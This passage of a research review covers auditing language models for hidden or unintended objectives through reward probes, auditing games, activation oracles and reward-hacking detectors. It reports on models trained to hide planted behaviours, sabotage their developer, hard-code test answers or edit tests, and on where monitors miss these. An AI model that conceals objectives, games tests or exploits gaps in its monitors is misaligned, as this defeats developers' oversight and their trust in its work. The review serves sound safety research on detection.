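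The study also shows that many reward functions can fit. The researchers saved 60 versions of the reward function over 60 passes through the training data. Eight had similar F1 scores, all above 0.80, but gave toxic and non-toxic sentences quite different rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because the versions could reflect the variety of human preferences. That seems too generous, since all eight come from one training run that used no information about how people's preferences differ. The loss also keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for toxic and non-toxic sentences grows, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops unless something else limits it.

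A more recent method, *IR³* (2026), stays closer to the theory. It mixes one reply from the tuned model with K replies from the starting model and trains a separate network R to pick out the tuned model's reply. The probability of picking reply i is

exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j).

If the tuned model's reply scores 2 and three others score 0, the probability is e² / (e² + 3), or about 71%. To identify the tuned model's reply as well as possible, the network has to learn the log-ratio between the two models, up to a constant for each prompt. It therefore estimates the implicit reward, divided by β, from samples alone. This would suit models whose developers release text but not probabilities. The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can still lead to the same model. The network will also learn any other trait that distinguishes the tuned model's replies, such as frequent use of lists,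 whether or not the feedback rewarded it.

### Probes beside the other methods

| Method | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward (Rafailov and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the tuned and starting models | How tuning changed a reply's probability |
| Endogenous reward (Li and colleagues) | Token probabilities from one model | How typical a reply is for that model |
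| Contrastive network (*IR³*) | Sampled replies from both models | What distinguishes the tuned model's replies |
| Linear reward (Joselowitz and colleagues) | Sampled replies from both models and the starting model's activations | What separates the two sets of replies |
| Probe on the tuned model | The tuned model's activations and labelled replies | Whatever in the activations predicts the labels |

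The implicit reward is a better first choice than a probe for finding out what a model learned from tuning, if both the tuned model and the original are available. It needs no labels and is computed by comparing the two models. It also ranked HH-RLHF pairs more accurately in Song and colleagues' experiment than Kirin's linear probe did, though the models and test pairs differed.

A probe works without the starting model, which developers often don't release. It can also read information before the model has written a reply, and researchers can alter the activations along its direction to see the effect. Liang, Li and colleagues give another reason to use activations in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, which studies whether answers are correct. They point out that confidence computed from token probabilities is often miscalibrated, and that style can mislead methods that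 read only the text.

No formula connects a probe's score to the reward used in training. The probe is trained to predict its labels, so it may predict people's preferences well even where the model learned something else. Researchers could test this on pairs where the implicit reward disagrees with the human label. A probe that agrees with the label on those pairs is detecting what people prefer, while one that agrees with the implicit reward is closer to detecting what tuning changed.

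## Can probes reveal an objective that differs from the intended one?

Probes can detect a known kind of misbehaviour very well, given enough labelled examples. An objective that nobody has thought of is much harder to find, because the auditor has no labels for it. Suppose a developer wants helpful answers, but the raters tend to prefer flattery. The raters then label flattering answers as helpful, and a probe trained on those labels learns to make the same mistake.

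Researchers usually get around this by planting an unintended objective in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. They often do, but in the largest comparison so far, tools that read activations helped less than well-designed ways of questioning the model.

### Reward, reinforced behaviour and goals

Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever computations led to passing programs, such as working through the problem carefully or copying the expected outputs from the tests. The trained model may also have a goal, which could be to solve the user's problem, to make the tests pass, or to get the reward itself.

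In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective captures what the developers want, from inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained model pursues that objective. They worried most about models that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own, because such a model could pursue the wrong one competently. In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. This can happen even if the reward function has no flaws.

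*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of an essay by Alex Turner, describes a common strategy based on the distinction between inner and outer alignment. The strategy is to capture what developers want in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that every step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

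In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Turner had already questioned the last step. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and that this process doesn't require the model to want reward. The forum post "When is reward ever the optimization target" contrasts his view with the writer gwern's, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

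The two views conflict less than they seem to. An algorithm can adjust a model's weights to increase reward without the model ever considering reward. Selecting models for high reward also doesn't favour those whose objective is reward if models whose objective is to make the tests pass earn just as much. However, language models are trained on text about reward and AI training before any reinforcement learning begins. A model could therefore already reason about what would score well, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

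A probe that predicts reward can't show whether the model's objective is to get reward, because a model whose only objective is to make its tests pass would need to make much the same prediction. A better experiment would offer the model a choice between finishing the task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

### When two objectives agree

Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers for each program. The first, c, is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second, v, is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails. In the training data, every correct program passes and every incorrect one fails, so c and v are always equal. A linear probe then computes

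s = w_c · c + w_v · v = (w_c + w_v) · c.

The data determine only the sum of the two weights. The table shows three probes that fit the training data perfectly.

| Program | c | v | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the expected outputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, but a visible test is wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

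A million more programs of the first two kinds wouldn't help. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives the equal weights, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². If the model happened to represent a pass as 2 instead of 1, the weights would be 0.4 for a pass and 0.2 for correctness. A pass would then add 0.8 to the score and correctness only 0.2. The probe would mostly follow the test results because the model represents a pass with a larger number, whichever outcome the model pursues.

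The last two rows of the table show which quantity the probe reads, but not which one the model pursues, since a model can represent both. To find out, the auditor needs a task where the two conflict. For example, if a visible test contains a wrong expected answer, no program can be correct and also pass. The auditor can then remove each quantity's direction from the activations and see whether the model switches between writing a correct program and writing one that passes.

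*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a fixed set of candidate solutions to programming tasks, including some that two evaluators score differently. R is the score from the evaluator used as the reward, and R* is the score from a more trustworthy one. "Robust-honest" solutions score at least 0.8 on both, while "narrow-honest" solutions score at least 0.8 on R but between 0.1 and 0.8 on R*. The set also includes hacks and ordinary failures. The researchers look for separate directions for the model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of the reward, and its reasoning about exploits, and then track these directions during training.

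Adding the narrow-honest solutions is sensible because a probe could otherwise separate hacks from good solutions just by detecting odd-looking code. Narrow-honest code was a real attempt at the task, but the two evaluators still judge it differently.

An auditor can build such test cases only after thinking of the alternative objective. Passing programs may also be longer than failing ones, have more comments, or look more like textbook solutions, and each possibility needs its own test cases. Tuning copies of the model on opposite rewards would break some of these correlations, but an auditor with only the finished model can't do that.

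### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants an objective in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. (A different Marks and his team built the first probes for learned feedback patterns.) They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, then trained it not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

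This result was encouraging because the model had learned to conceal what the teams were looking for. But with only four teams, the underlying success rate could be from about 20% to 99%. Crediting a team's success to a single tool would also require comparing many audits with and without that tool, and a team can't repeat an audit once it has learned the answer.

Language models can repeat an audit as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, introduced several such agents. One holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic has also released an open-source replication of the model from the original game.

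Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools more systematically. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and hardcoding answers to impossible programming problems. They did this in two ways, training on either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either example replies or KTO, which also penalises confessions. This gave them 56 models.

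The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
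| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three successful tools in the table reads activations. When the agent had to write the prompts for these tools itself instead of using the generated ones, it did no better than with chat alone.

Five tools, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering, read or changed activations. None was a probe trained on labels, since an auditor has no labels for a behaviour that is still unknown. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on example replies. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations and then on example replies, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the KTO-trained models.

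Activation tools made a large difference in some cases. On one version of a model with a planted scepticism toward AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits without any access to activations when it could choose how the model's reply began.

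A tool can also find the right evidence without the auditing agent understanding it. In the model that hardcodes test answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hardcoding. A stronger agent might have used this clue better, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the activations lacked the information.

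These success rates don't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. An auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten, and there might be nothing to find.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models for comparison in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made the test easier. Two benign models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, because an auditor who wrongly flags 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time.

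### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles need no labels for the hidden objective. An oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an oracle on about a million examples, from which it learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the activations it received.

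The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation h at that position to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This adds a vector with the direction of v and the length of h. Without this adjustment, vectors from different layers could be far too large or too small for the oracle to use.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from an instruction-tuned model, then used it on fine-tuned versions of that model without further training. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, models followed hidden instructions written in an encoding, and the oracle identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle matched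 or beat the best method without access to activations on two of the three kinds of secret tested.

They also tested oracles on models tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the tuned and original models' activations and scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as Minder and colleagues' method. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the topic, such as risky finance. Higher scores require noticing that something is wrong with the model more generally, but most of these models behaved normally outside their topic. The result therefore shows that an oracle can identify what a model was tuned on, but not that it can identify the model's objective.

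An oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models that had learned facts about fictional people. The text contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to state a fact such as their favourite food. On the three open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% before oracle training. The text didn't contain these answers, so some of the information came from what the models had learned. The oracles still missed most of what the models knew, since the models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly.

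Wrong answers are a bigger problem for auditing than missing ones, because an oracle can invent a hidden objective that sounds plausible. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and found that oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer of them, though they still invented answers frequently.

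One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 right and 534 wrong without the filter. The filter is probably useful to an auditor who has to follow up every answer, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

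Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 when Bauer and colleagues compared the strength of "Yes" and "No" instead of taking the answer literally. The oracle's output contained useful information, but an auditor would need a cut-off to turn it into a decision. Choosing a good cut-off requires labelled examples, which brings back the original difficulty.

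If labels are available, a linear probe is a better choice than an oracle. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks and found that the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. For coding models, much of it is visible in the finished program, so researchers can label examples and train a probe on them.

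*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) labels each text by whether it came from a version of a model tuned to reward hack or from a control version. The researchers pass the activations of both versions through a sparse autoencoder, compress the result and fit a logistic regression at each layer. Nobody has to judge individual replies, but the probe can use any difference between the two versions, including differences in style.

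*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels the behavior of a single model, Qwen3-8B. The model gets up to three attempts at a programming problem, and in one setting it can also edit the tests. Some problems include a deliberately wrong test, so an honest solution fails. GPT-5.4 then judges whether the final files show a shortcut, such as weakened tests or hard-coded outputs.

The main activation probe scores each token and averages the eight highest scores. This helps it detect shortcuts that take up only a small part of a reply. If eight tokens out of 600 score 5 and the others score 0, the overall average is 0.07, but the average of the top eight is 5.

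Jiang and colleagues measure accuracy by calculating the AUROC separately for each problem and then averaging the results. A probe therefore can't do well just by detecting which problems invite cheating. All the test problems were new to the probes.

| Detector | All problems | Model can edit tests | Model can't edit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen3-8B to judge | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
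| Activation probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Probe on activations after a question about honesty | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Activation probes and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The activation probe is very accurate, but overall it does no better than a classifier that uses 22 simple features of the code and tests. The difference is 0.002 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.009). Some of these features describe changes to the tests. GPT-5.4 was also given those changes when it assigned the labels, so the classifier has an advantage when the model can edit tests.

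Combining activations with file features helps. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of honest attempts, the combination catches 99% of shortcuts, while the probes that follow a question about honesty catch 91–93%. The activation probe can also run before the code is finished, with an AUROC of 0.917 halfway through the final reply and 0.982 when it is 90% of the way through.

The original prompts instructed the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and one counted recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs as success. A model that hard-codes answers under these instructions is arguably following them, so detecting the hard-coding doesn't show that a probe can find an unintended objective.

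Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested the probes, without retraining, on prompts that no longer encouraged shortcuts. When the model couldn't edit the tests, it took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 attempts. The activation probe caught 27 of these (73%) and wrongly flagged roughly four honest attempts (about 0.1%).

When the model could edit the tests, removing the encouragement made no clear difference, and the model took shortcuts in 593 of 3,040 attempts. The probe caught 82% of these but also flagged 3% of honest attempts, compared with 1% on the original test set at the same cut-off. About 13% of its alarms were false. The probe transferred reasonably well to the new prompts, but an auditor who relied on the original false-alarm rate would have expected a third as many false alarms.

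The choice of label matters more than the choice of detector. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors with only successful exploits as positive examples and failed attempts to cheat as negative ones. In the setting with editable tests, the activation probe trained this way had an AUROC of 0.968 for successful exploits but 0.650 for all attempts. Several other detectors scored well below 0.5 for all attempts, so they usually ranked shortcuts below honest work. A developer who checked these detectors only on successful exploits would have thought they worked well.

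Even with good labels, these probes detect what the model does, not why. One model might hard-code an answer to get the reward, and another because it interprets the user's instructions literally, but both attempts would get the same label. Further training can also weaken a probe's readings, so developers have to test the probe again on each new version of the model.

### How unplanned objectives differ from planted ones

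When researchers plant an objective, they can compare the auditor's answer with a short description of it. An objective that arises unintentionally may have no such description. For example, a model might learn to agree with users about their writing but not about medicine, or to cut corners only when a task is long. If an auditor found only half of such a pattern, it would be unclear whether to count that as a success.

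Planting an objective also tends to change the model in simpler ways than realistic training would. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces, which may make their models easier to audit. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the training data for several models to reduce this problem, but they still expect realistic training to cause richer changes. Unplanned objectives would probably develop over long training on many kinds of task, alongside the behaviour developers wanted.

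The planting method strongly affects the results. Averaged over all the tools, the agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the models had been trained on documents and then on example replies, but in only 22.2% when they had been trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, though the 14 behaviours were the same. Detection rates from such experiments therefore depend partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which method produces models most like those with an unplanned objective.

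The shortcuts that Qwen3-8B took without encouragement are a step toward more realistic tests, since Jiang and colleagues hadn't trained the model to take them. Researchers could go further by training models on a reward with flaws they haven't yet identified. One team would use the activations to predict how each model will misbehave, and another would test the models' behaviour extensively without seeing those predictions. The second team's findings would supply the missing labels and show how often the first team raised a false alarm.
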